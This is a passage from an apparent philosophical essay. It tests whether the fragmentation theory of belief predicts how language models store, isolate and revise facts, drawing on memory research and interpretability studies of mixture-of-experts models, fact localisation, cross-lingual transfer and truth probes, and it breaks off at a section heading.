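Context models can also explain why memories sometimes seem to come in groups. *Event boundaries shape temporal organization of memory by resetting temporal context* proposes a model in which context changes slowly during an event and is reset at the start of a new one. This explains why people remember the order of two items better when both belong to the same event. The model also explains why they remember the order better when the items are further apart in time.

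*Neural Temporal Context Reinstatement of Event Structure During Memory Recall* reports recordings of electrical brain activity from 170 people that fit this idea. Activity patterns were less similar for two items separated by an event boundary than for two items in the same event, and traces of this difference returned when people recalled the items. A context model predicted both results. A boundary can therefore weaken the connection between memories without putting them in separate stores.

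### One store that is only half open

Suppose that entering another room changed a person's context so completely that they could recall nothing from the previous room. We could describe this as one store, only part of which the person can access at a time, or as two stores that they can access one at a time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between these descriptions, so they can't use the number of stores to distinguish their theory from a context model this extreme.

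But Bendaña and Mandelbaum still make claims about which beliefs become available together, how far a revision spreads, and whether a person can change one copy of a belief without changing another. Norby's picture, in which each memory has its own cues, gives us no reason to expect beliefs to become available in groups.

The claim about copies is the hardest to test. Suppose Ruth can remember both at home and at the office that a swim costs £5. She might have two copies of this belief, or one that she can reach from both places. One evening at home, she learns that the price has gone up to £6. If she has one copy and changes it, she will say £6 at the office the next day. If she has two and changes only the one she uses at home, she will say £5. But she might also say £5 if she has a single memory in which nothing is overwritten. Learning the new price would then add a record linked to her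 home, and at the office she would still recall the old one.

Research on distressing memories suggests one way to investigate such questions. In *Intrusive Memories and Voluntary Memory of a Trauma Film*, people watched a distressing film and then did a demanding task, which interfered with memories that later came to mind unbidden but not with deliberate recall. If both kinds of remembering use the same memory trace, the difference must come from how the researchers tested them, and should shrink or disappear when the tests are more alike. The researchers varied three features of the tests, and the difference remained. They concluded that a single trace was hard to reconcile with their data, though they accepted that some other feature of the tests might be responsible.

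An experimenter could test beliefs similarly, by giving people equally good reminders of what they had learned in each of two rooms. If people still used different beliefs in the two rooms, separate storage would be more plausible. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the experimenter might have missed a relevant cue, but the experiment would be a start on a problem that Bendaña and Mandelbaum say they have no idea how to approach.

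### Tests of grouping and revision

One test of whether beliefs become available in groups is how often people recall nothing. Suppose people learn ten unrelated facts in a room. A few days later, somewhere else, they see a photograph of the room's door and recall four of the facts on average. If each fact has a 40 per cent chance of being recalled, independently of the others, the chance of recalling none is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the photograph makes the fragment available only half of the time, and people then recall 80 per cent of its contents, the average is still four, but they recall nothing about half of the time.

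The experimenter would have to repeat this with several rooms for each person, since some people have better memories than others. A strong all-or-nothing pattern would be hard to explain if each fact had its own cues. A context model could explain it if people recovered either the whole context or none of it, but such a context would effectively be a fragment.

The sharpness of the group's edges would also help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the experimenter reminds people of the last fact they learned before leaving one room for the next. If opening a fragment makes all its contents available, the reminder should make everything they learned in the first room easier to recall, but nothing they learned in the second. If context changes gradually, the reminder should help most with facts learned at about the same time, and may help a little with facts learned just after they went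 through the door.

A second experiment could test how far revision spreads. Participants would learn the same ten claims about a little-known island in each of two rooms. Back in the first room, the experimenter would tell them that all ten were false, but remind them of only five of the original claims while correcting them. Fragmentation predicts that they will revise all ten claims in the first room, because the mind is supposed to remove contradictions within a fragment automatically. It predicts that they will revise none in the second room, because those copies are in a separate fragment. If there is one memory and revision depends on having the old claim in mind, the five claims with reminders should change more than the others, and this difference should also appear in the second room.

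The studies of corrected headlines already suggest that reminders help even when people stay in the same place, though that doesn't rule out groups.

Groups might also form for reasons largely unrelated to place. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes a model in which an animal infers a hidden cause for each experience and updates what it expects from that cause. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone might attribute a series of tones without shocks to a different cause. It would then learn about the new cause and leave the old association mostly intact. As time passes, the most recent cause loses its advantage over earlier ones, which could explain why an extinguished fear returns.

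This model allows revision to stop at the edge of a group of experiences, but the experiences in a group share a cause instead of a room. An experimenter could test the two accounts by stopping the shocks suddenly for some rats and gradually for others, all in the room where they first learned to fear the tone. If fragments belong to places, both sets of rats should revise the original association. If rats group experiences by cause, the sudden change is more likely to suggest a new cause, so the fear should return more strongly in the rats whose shocks stopped suddenly.

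## What would the theory predict about the inside of a trained language model?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's chapter is about human minds and makes no claims about language models, so we have to work out any predictions from their theses. The predictions are worth working out because researchers can run experiments on language models that they can't run on people, such as switching off a chosen part and asking the same question again. Since the theory applies to stored information of any kind, we don't need to settle whether a language model believes anything.

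A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It is a network of simple calculating units, called neurons, arranged in many layers. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how the units affect one another, and a large model has billions of them. Training runs the model on text and adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. As the finished model processes a user's text, called the prompt, its units take on temporary values called activations. The parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, so they must contain whatever the model has retained from training.

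### From theses to measurements

For a language model, the text it is processing takes the place of physical surroundings as the context, including the language, the kind of document and the form of the question. With that substitution, each thesis predicts something different from what we would expect of a single shared store.

| Thesis | If the model has fragments | If the model has one shared store |
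|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Switching off certain parts removes a fact in one context but not in another. | Damage that removes a fact in one context removes it in all of them. |
| Redundancy | A fact survives the loss of one part because another part holds a copy. | Losing the part that holds a fact removes it for good. |
| Locality | Changing a fact in one context leaves the answers in other contexts as they were. | The new answer appears in every context. |
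| Inconsistency | Contradictory answers persist in different contexts until both appear together. | Learning one answer weakens the other, whether or not they appear together. |
| Multiple Resistance | Facts with more copies are harder to change. | There are no copies, so something else makes facts hard to change. |
| Environmental Principle | Where the model stores a fact depends on the setting in which it learned the fact. | The setting makes no difference to where the model stores a fact. |

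In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) developed tests that suit Isolation well, and they report finding parts of models that pass them. Suppose we think certain neurons supply the capital of France when the model answers an open question. They are necessary if the model stops answering "Paris" when we switch them off. They are specific if, with them off, the model can still pick Paris from a list and name other capitals. To test whether they are sufficient, we replace "France" in the question with a meaningless placeholder and copy in the activations these neurons had for the original question. If the model now answers "Paris", the neurons carried enough information to identify the fact.

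If a model's answers draw on a simple shared store, changing the form of a question should also change the probability of the correct answer by the same factor for every fact. Suppose the model gives the correct capital a probability of 0.8 for France and 0.4 for Peru when the question is open. If a fill-in-the-blank question halves the first probability, it should halve the second too. Elhelo and colleagues test for departures from this pattern, but some departures are compatible with a shared store. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the wrong options may happen to be more plausible for Peru than for France.

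Isolation and Redundancy make compatible predictions if copies of a part belong to different contexts, although they can seem to conflict because a part isn't necessary if a copy elsewhere can replace it. If each context has its own copy, switching off the one that the model uses for open questions should spoil its answers to those questions but not its choices from a list. If a second copy takes over within the same context, it is a backup rather than a fragment. As Elhelo and colleagues point out, finding parts that are specific to one kind of question doesn't show how many interchangeable copies there are.

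Multiple Resistance needs a more careful test, because a fact that appears in many settings usually also appears more often. We could train a model on one fact 100 times in a single kind of document, and on another fact 20 times in each of five kinds. If more copies make a fact harder to change, the second fact should take more retraining to change everywhere, even though both appeared equally often.

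### Where the comparison breaks down

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that a closed fragment plays no part in what a person is currently doing. Most early language models were dense. Dense models process every input with all their parameters (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026). No part of a dense model is ever closed, so isolation can only mean that some parts affect the answer in one context and have little or no effect in another.

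Even a clear difference of this kind may not show where the model stores a fact. Switching off a part might destroy the fact, or it might only stop one form of question from retrieving a fact stored elsewhere. Two fragments might also use the same neurons in different patterns, so failing to find separate parts wouldn't refute the theory.

Merging is harder to apply to language models. After Ruth's two fragments merge, she should still have the corrected belief about the swimming pool the next morning. If a user puts two contradictory leaflets about the pool into a prompt, a model may work out which one is right and give a sensible answer. But this changes only the activations, so the next user, who provides neither leaflet, gets a model with the same parameters. A lasting resolution would require further training.

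Training also has no obvious counterpart to the discomfort that is supposed to make people remove contradictions. The closest candidate is prediction error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose half the documents about an invented person say that she was born in Bern and half say Lyon, and nothing else in them indicates which city will follow. A model that gives each city a probability of 0.5 has an average error of 0.69, while one that gives Bern 0.99 and Lyon 0.01 has an average error of 2.31. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving both cities equal probability, whereas a person with both beliefs in one fragment is supposed to give one of them up.

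If the answer is always Bern in letters and always Lyon in reports, the model can reduce its error further, to close to zero, by giving a different answer in each kind of document. Training therefore rewards the contradiction, and merging the two answers would make the model worse at its task.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people, and trained a twin of each model without the contradictions. Confidence rose together in the two models through most of their layers, but in the last few it fell in the model trained on contradictions and kept rising in its twin. The drop could reflect the detection of a conflict, but hedging between two answers would produce the same pattern. They also found no evidence of a common set of components that resolves conflicts, though we might have expected one if models had anything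 like Merge.

### Models that use only some of their parts

The comparison with fragments seems closer in mixture-of-experts models, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call the dominant choice for scaling language models. Some layers of these models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each word. According to Lasy and colleagues, such models can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on a given input. The remaining parameters are inactive, as a closed fragment is supposed to be.

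However, the router makes a new selection at every word, and experts don't seem to correspond to bodies of knowledge. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert covered one subject, its features should all have fallen into one group. On average, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups, compared with about 17 for random sorting.

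Lasy and colleagues suggest that this happens because unrelated subjects rarely come up together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. If they are right, experts group information by nearly the opposite rule to fragments. Cowardice and warblers are both in your Bar Bert fragment because you came across both at Bar Bert, whereas an expert can handle both because they rarely appear in the same text.

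Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at individual neurons instead. For subjects such as mathematics, medicine and computer code, they picked out the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples on different subjects. The neurons for a subject were spread across experts that also served other subjects.

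This shows that access is selective, but access to a shared store would be selective too. Someone who looks up a medical term and a theorem in the same encyclopedia will open it at different pages. More relevantly, the important neurons also depended on the form of the task. The overlap was only about 35 per cent when two samples covered the same subject but one consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of text to generate, against more than 60 per cent for two samples in the same form. But a neuron that helps to process multiple-choice questions needn't store any facts.

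In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same questions about particular facts in up to 42 languages, and looked for experts that the router favoured when the answer was right but not when it was wrong. When they switched off an average of 20 of GLM-4.5-Air's 5,760 experts per question, 48 per cent of the answers that had been correct became wrong, compared with 5 per cent when they switched off random experts. In the other model, the figures were 35.5 and 4.4 per cent.

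Bandarkar and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air on 381 questions, and the model could still answer 312 of them correctly in at least one language. They think models have backup routes to the same fact, which would fit Redundancy, but the search may have missed some of the experts that mattered. They also warn that an expert may be needed to retrieve a fact even if it doesn't store that fact.

Switching off experts was much less effective for facts that the model knew in more than 80 per cent of the languages. Multiple Resistance would predict this if widely known facts have more copies. The result could also reflect a flaw in the method, which has little to compare when there are few wrong answers. In that case, the method should have done equally badly when there were few right answers, but the researchers report no clear trend of that sort. Their own explanation, which they consider speculative,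 is that such knowledge is more robust.

Researchers can build a model that behaves more as the theory predicts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) routed every word in a document to experts from a common pool, for example 32 out of 128, while different documents could have different pools. The pools came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics and code. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

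Like a fragment, a pool opens for a whole document and stays open. But the router selects the pool by the document's content, so two documents about algebra will tend to open the same pool wherever they come from. The Environmental Principle would put them in different fragments if the reader found them in different places, and would put an article about birds in the same fragment as an algebra document found in the same place.

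### An experiment with invented people

None of these studies tested whether models separate information by an irrelevant setting. The study closest to such a test is *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, by Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), who trained models with only about two million parameters on invented facts in two invented languages. Whether a model represented the languages separately depended on how easy they were to tell apart and on how much the language revealed about the answer. This suggests a difference from the Environmental Principle, under which entering a new place opens a new fragment whether or not that is useful.

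Invented biographies suit such experiments. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains that none of the facts can be worked out from the others, that the experimenter controls how often each appears, and that small models store and use them in much the same way as large ones. A test of Fragmentation could use 4,000 invented people and two kinds of document, letters and reports. For 1,000 people, the letters would give a different birth city from the reports. For another 1,000, both would give the same city. A third group would appear only in letters and a fourth only in reports.

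1. Write each fact in many different wordings, keep some wordings back for testing, and mention every city equally often in letters and reports.
2. Train a small model from scratch on all the documents in random order. The order matters because, as *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) argues, training in two stages encourages memorisation, while mixed training teaches knowledge.
3. Train a twin on the same documents, except that the letters and reports never disagree.
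4. Ask the model about people it has met only in letters, using the wording of a report, and the other way round.
5. Take 500 of the people whose cities agree, and search for parts whose loss spoils the model's answers about them in letters but not in reports. Then switch off the same parts and ask about the other 500.
6. Teach the model a new city for 200 of the people whose cities agree, using only letters, and for another 200 using only reports. Keep repeating the facts about everyone else so that the model doesn't forget them.
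7. For 200 of the people whose cities differ, add documents that mention both cities. For another 200, add the same number of mentions in separate documents.

To calculate a spread score from the result of step 6, we divide the rise in the new city's probability in the other kind of document by its rise in the kind used for retraining. If retraining on letters raises the probability from 0 to 0.9 in letters and from 0 to 0.09 in reports, the score is 0.1.

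| Measurement | Fragments | One store, same recall everywhere | One store, context-sensitive recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from letters, asked about in a report (step 4) | Close to guessing | As good as in letters | Worse than in letters, but well above guessing |
| Parts found with 500 people, tested on 500 others (step 5) | Their loss also spoils answers about the new people, but only in letters | There are no such parts | There are no such parts, or they work only for the people used to find them |
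| Spread score (step 6) | Near 0 | Near 1 | Anywhere in between |
| People with two cities (step 7) | One city wins, but only after both appear together | The model hedges in both kinds of document | The model keeps giving a different city in each |

The spread score is the most direct test of Locality, but it can't establish Locality alone, because a single memory with a separate record of every document could also give the new city in letters and the old one in reports. Step 5 is meant to rule this out. If each record has its own place in the network, the parts that matter for the first 500 people should not predict which parts matter for the next 500, whereas if there is a fragment for letters, the same parts should matter for everyone in it. Step 7 is the least informative, because training rewards the model for keeping both cities. If neither city replaced the other, that might only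 mean that models have nothing like Merge.

The twin tests the Environmental Principle. For the main model, the kind of document helps predict the city for a quarter of the people, so any efficient learner would benefit from separating letters from reports. For the twin, the kind of document doesn't help predict anyone's city. If fragments form just because the settings differ, the twin should have them too. If only the main model has them, then fragments form where they are useful.

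Before trusting any of these results, the experimenter should run the same tests on a model that definitely has separate stores. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes how to build one by training each expert on its own collection of documents and combining the experts afterwards. A user can then include or leave out any expert. If one expert is trained on the letters and another on the reports, steps 4 to 6 should all give the results in the column for fragments. If they don't, the tests can't detect fragments even in a model built to have them.

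## Do language models store one fact separately for different uses?

Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can say so when a friend asks, fill in the missing word in a sentence, and tick "true" on a quiz. If a language model keeps its facts in one shared store, learning a fact should let it answer every kind of question about that fact, as long as it can handle that kind of question at all. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by tracking when facts appeared during training, then searched trained models for the parts that produce individual answers.

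### Learning a fact in one format but not another

The researchers followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved at many points along the way. The facts were about countries' capitals and official languages, the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings of each.

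| Format | Example | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities to choose from | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital of France? | 41.9% |
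| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | 65.3% |

A fact counted as learned in a format once the model's average probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it had learned a quarter of the facts in that format. Suppose the model can answer an open question about the capital of Peru at step 90,000 of training and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. If both formats use a shared store, the model should be able to pick Lima from a list by step 99,000. If it can't, the case counts against a shared store.

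Of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 allowed a fair test. The fact appeared late or never in 47.9 per cent of those. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3 per cent, but it fell to 33.5 per cent when the researchers required a probability above 0.8.

Some of these failures arise because some formats require less knowledge than others. One multiple-choice example offers Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, so a model that merely associates Paris with France can choose correctly without having learned that Paris is the capital. As with Lucille and the youngest von Trapp child, the question supplies part of the answer. This would explain why facts that the model could at first only recognise, from options or a statement, seldom appeared on time in other formats (3 to 42 per cent of the time, excluding true-or-false questions). For facts that it could already produce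 unaided, the range was 40 to 90 per cent. Elhelo and colleagues also think that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing one.

Completion can miss facts that a model has learned. "The capital city of France is" can correctly continue with "one of" or "home to", so a model might have learned the fact and still give "Paris" a probability below 0.6. The fairest comparison is between filling in a blank and answering an open question, since both call for the name of a city and neither offers options. Facts that the model learned by filling in blanks also reliably appeared in its answers to open questions, as a shared store predicts.

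The researchers also measured departures from a pattern in which changing the format lowers the probability of the right answer by the same factor for every fact. In the finished 7-billion-parameter model, these departures accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that probability. Random differences between wordings would produce only three or four of those 23 points, so the departures are real. But differences between wordings within a format accounted for 39 per cent of the variation, and that is a poor reason to conclude that the model has a separate store for each wording.

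### Searching for the parts behind an answer

Answers can vary for many reasons, so the researchers also looked inside four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. They searched for parts that were necessary, sufficient and specific for one fact in one format. The parts could be neurons or attention heads, which carry information from one word in a text to another. For each fact and format, a program adjusted the selection of parts 2,500 times to reduce a total penalty, roughly:

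penalty = how well the answer survives without the parts + how far restoring the parts fails to bring it back + how much other answers change + 10 × the share of parts selected

The researchers then tested the selected parts on wordings and facts that the search hadn't used. In their main example, countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts for one fact in one format cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8 per cent. In the placeholder test of sufficiency, the parts' original activations restored 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 10 to 93 per cent on the targeted fact and format, and changed by at most 2 per cent elsewhere.

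These numbers are striking, but the search rewards separable parts. A saboteur with enough time to plan could probably stop the 8:15 train to Leeds without delaying any other train, perhaps by hiding one driver's keys, but that wouldn't show that the railway has separate tracks for the 8:15. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, there may similarly be many ways to disrupt one answer without affecting the rest. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they measured the effects on material not used in the search. This shows that the parts have these effects, but not that they are the natural units in which the model stores facts.

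The small overlap between the parts for different formats is open to the same objection. At first the researchers didn't let the program select the same part for two formats of one fact. When they dropped this rule, of the neurons selected for either format, only about 5 per cent were selected for both. At that rate, two selections of 100 neurons would share about ten, compared with fewer than one if the program had picked at random from the same layers. But even without the rule, the search penalised any part that mattered in another format, so it would tend to leave out shared neurons.

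Separation was also weaker in some formats. The researchers calculated a score that is 0 when switching off the parts destroys the target answer and changes nothing else. It averaged 0.12 for open questions and 0.15 for ordinary multiple choice, but 0.24 for negative multiple choice and 0.25 for true-or-false questions. A high score can mean that formats share parts or that the search missed some of the parts behind the answer. For example, the score would be 0.2 if switching off the parts cut accuracy on the target by only 40 per cent and harmed nothing else.

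### Reasoning in steps

Models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first. To investigate why, Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parts of Gemma-2-9B they had found behind facts about landmarks in the format they were testing. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. They then switched off the parts for a different format, choosing for each fact the format that reduced accuracy most. Accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 per cent when it reasoned first.

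The researchers conclude that reasoning draws on encodings tied to other formats. This is plausible, because a model asked to judge whether a landmark is in France might first write a sentence saying where it is. The model would produce that sentence much as it would answer an open question, and could then use it to make the judgment. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's terms, the new sentence would change the context and so open another fragment.

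The result would be the same if the model stored the fact once and could retrieve it by several routes, since each sentence is another chance to retrieve it. Some of the extra damage may also come from the length of the response, because reasoning has more places for an error than a direct answer does, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

### Storage or retrieval?

Elhelo and colleagues argue that their results rule out a single store with a separate means of retrieval for each format. On that account, damaging the store should remove the fact from every format, and damaging a format's means of retrieval should affect every fact in that format, but damaging the parts they found had neither effect. They add that anything specific to one fact in one format already encodes that fact, whether we call it storage or retrieval.

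But the distinction does matter for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory. Imagine a library with one book about warblers and two card catalogues, one by author and one by subject. If someone removes the book's subject card, readers can't find it by subject, but they can still find it by author and can still find every other book by subject. If a reader forgets what they came for, the card is enough to lead them to the book. So the card is necessary, specific and sufficient by these tests, although the library has only one copy of the book. If there were two copies, as with the household's two phone books, someone could correct one and leave the mistake in the other. The neurons that pass these tests might be more like cards than books. When the researchers copied activations into a question without a country's name, the rest of the model was intact. The activations could have supplied only the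 country, and the model could have retrieved the language from elsewhere.

An experiment on capitals in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports this picture. One model learned some facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". Another learned the same facts as statements and in four additional forms, such as "Capital of A: B". Both models then received identical training on new facts, always as statements. Both could complete nearly all of the new statements, but the model that had practiced the additional forms was better at retrieving the new facts through them. Neither model had seen the new facts in those forms, so practice with the old facts must have taught a general way of retrieving. The earlier practice might also have changed how the model stored the new facts, but a shared store with a learned means of retrieval is the simpler explanation.

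Practice at answering questions about some memorised facts doesn't always enable a model to answer questions about others. In an experiment from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised the biographies of invented people with over 99 per cent accuracy and then practised answering questions about half of the people. It still got almost every question about the other half wrong. Varying the text of the original biographies helped, which suggests that how a model first learns a fact affects where it can use it later. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that training on varied examples similarly narrowed an accuracy gap between types of question to 3 or 4 percentage points.

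Some evidence also suggests that different answers pass through a common step. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) measured how a model's activations differ between one continent and another, using questions about countries that call for a noun, such as "Africa". It then added this difference to the activations for questions that call for an adjective, such as "African". The intervention worked for both kinds of answer in all three models tested. However, it took place in a late layer, after the model had processed the question, so the model could have reached the common step from one store or from two.

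Even if the parts that Elhelo and colleagues found contain separate copies, each is too small to be a fragment. When Ruth's work fragment opens, everything in it becomes available, so losing that fragment should affect many beliefs. The parts that the model uses to answer open questions about France's official language had little effect on its answers to open questions about other countries. But the search couldn't have found a larger unit, because it penalised parts that affected other facts.

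The formats are also ways of asking about a fact, whereas the Environmental Principle concerns the setting in which someone learned it. A model may have read that Paris is the capital of France in thousands of articles, quizzes and conversations. Experiments with different languages test the theory more directly, because researchers can control the language in which a model learns each fact.

### The same fact in two languages

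In Blum and colleagues' experiments with invented languages, small models recalled over 99 per cent of facts in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language varied from 40 to 100 per cent. The researchers measured how similar a model's activations were for the same fact in the two languages, compared with their similarity within one language. Across training runs, this score correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97.

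A correlation this high suggests that models transfer facts when they represent the two languages in a common way, but the transfer and the common representation could both result from training data that states more facts in both languages. In an experiment that helps separate these explanations, the researchers added new facts, each in only one language, so that every answer became equally common in both, and transfer improved. When they instead added the same facts in the language where each answer was already more common, transfer got worse. Neither change put more facts into both languages, so the changes in transfer came from how well the language predicted the answer.

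One of the models transferred birth and death years perfectly between languages, but not birth and death cities. This is hard to explain if the model has a separate fragment for each language, because everything it learned in one language should then be equally hard to reach from the other. The model seems instead to share some kinds of fact between languages and store others separately.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that models can also separate information when this serves no purpose. They trained models on English text in up to eight versions, which differed only in the codes that stood for each word and had no codes in common. One model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given level of performance with eight versions as with one. If it had learned each version entirely separately, we might expect it to need about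 eight times as many.

This inefficiency was avoidable. When the researchers gave the eight codes for each word the same starting values, training on several versions was as efficient as training on one. Ordinary training starts from unrelated values and doesn't reach this solution. A model can also learn that two things correspond without storing them together. When the models were shown the same passage in two versions, they learned to translate almost perfectly but usually still learned the versions largely separately. The exception was when there were many versions and enough translated text.

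Howe and Wingate also taught small models facts about 15,000 invented people. A model that saw only biographies continued them correctly 83.8 per cent of the time. When the training also included questions and answers about the same facts, this fell to 18.8 per cent, although the model answered nearly all of the questions correctly. It had learned the facts for questions but mostly couldn't use them in biographies. Lack of practice can't explain this, because its training included biographies throughout. Accuracy on biographies was higher, at 51.5 per cent, when the two formats used different symbols, which prevented any sharing between them.

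This is some of the best evidence that a model can fail to use a common store. But the researchers deliberately chose more facts than a model with 35 million parameters could easily memorise. A larger model might have room for both formats, and might be better at finding what they have in common. Howe and Wingate accept that the separation could disappear with scale. However, they point to a 2025 study of facts that Wikipedia contains in only one language, which leading models answering without reasoning failed to recall in other languages.

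### Early and late copies

A model might also store a fact in more than one place within a single language. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) taught OLMo-7b new facts by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), then tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. For example, if it learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it should predict that people in his city speak Japanese. If it learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, it should name him as the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

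The researchers repeated the fine-tuning while preventing some layers from changing. The table shows the average number of wrong answers the model ranked above the right one.

| Layers that couldn't change | Language spoken in John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All 32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

With either group of layers fixed, the model still recalled the new facts perfectly, but the conclusions it could draw from them depended on which group was fixed. This makes sense because a model works through its layers in order. To get from John Doe to Japanese, it has to retrieve Tokyo early enough for later layers to look up the language. To get from the temple to the mayor, it has to identify Tokyo before it can retrieve the mayor.

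This resembles Redundancy more closely than the results about formats do, because the same fact can be in two places and support different inferences in each. But both groups of layers process every text, so neither copy is ever closed. The experiment shows where a model can store a fact when part of the model can't change, and it may store the fact elsewhere when all of it can. Feng and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to use both places, since nothing during fine-tuning indicates which conclusions the model will need to draw later.

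Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found two routes to a fine-tuned fact without blocking either during training. They taught models which actors had appeared together in invented films, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned parameters swapped in only at certain words. Swapping them in at the first actor's name was sometimes enough for the model to name the other actor, and so was swapping them in at the last word before the answer. Doing both restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while swapping them in everywhere else restored almost none. Both routes can complete the same sentence, so where either is enough, the other is more like a backup than a fragment for a different context.

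### Two versions of one fact

Copies that disagree would be closer to what Bendaña and Mandelbaum have in mind. Pham and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce each version of a contradictory fact, such as two universities for the same person. For each version, they picked the 30 attention heads that contributed most, then excluded those that supported both, which left an average of 7 to 14 heads per person, depending on the model. When they amplified the heads for the version that a model hadn't given, its answer switched at least 97 per cent of the time in all four models.

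For contradictions about real people and events, the same method worked 56 to 87 per cent of the time, and fewer heads supported only one version. The researchers attribute this to the many uncontrolled mentions of both answers in the models' earlier training. They suggest that separate circuits may extract the two versions, and that the prompt determines which one the model outputs.

Finding attention heads that favour each answer doesn't show that the facts are in separate stores, because a model that can give two different answers must differ somewhere inside when it gives one and not the other. The two versions came from similar biographies and competed in response to the same prompt, so they didn't belong to different settings. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, such a contradiction should be inside one fragment, where the mind would remove it, but the models kept both versions.

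### Is there one signal for truth?

Researchers have looked for a signal inside language models that distinguishes true statements from false ones. If a model stored facts separately for different uses, each store might have its own signal. To find such a signal, researchers train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. They can then test the probe on other questions.

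In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions and found that most worked much less well on other sets. They also compared the probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two probes weight the activations in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Most pairs scored below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower figures for three sets of questions, with no pair above 0.31 in any of five models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the instructions in a prompt can matter too.

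But Azizian and colleagues' probes did transfer between three sets of general-knowledge questions, and the probes for two of these sets had a similarity above 0.7. The signal was therefore largely shared where the questions were most alike in what they required. The probes for arithmetic and biology differed from the others. A mistake in arithmetic is usually a mistake in calculation, so we wouldn't expect it to look like a failure to remember a capital city, even in a model with one store of facts.

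A probe can also fail to transfer even when a shared signal exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and fiction, but did little better than guessing when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. Yet a single probe trained on all of these cases worked well on all of them. The researchers conclude that models contain both general and specialised signals, and that a probe trained on one kind of case picks up a mixture of the two.

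They also tested whether the signals affect what a model does. Strengthening a specialised signal made the model more confident in correct answers, while strengthening the general one made its performance slightly worse. Researchers can read a general signal of truth from the model's activations, but the model may not use it to produce its answers. Psychofunctionalists define a state by its causal role, so for them a signal that the model does not use to produce its answers would be poor evidence that the model treats all its facts as parts of one body of belief.

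## Does changing a fact in one context change it in others?

If Ruth reads at home that the swimming pool is open on Mondays, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect her to change her mind at home but not at the office. We can look for the same pattern in a language model by changing a fact in one kind of text and asking about it in others. In 2021, Hase and colleagues ran an early version of this test, checking whether an update carried over to paraphrases of a fact and statements that followed from it. Recent studies use harder questions, and some also check whether the old fact remains in the model.

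### Three ways to change a fact

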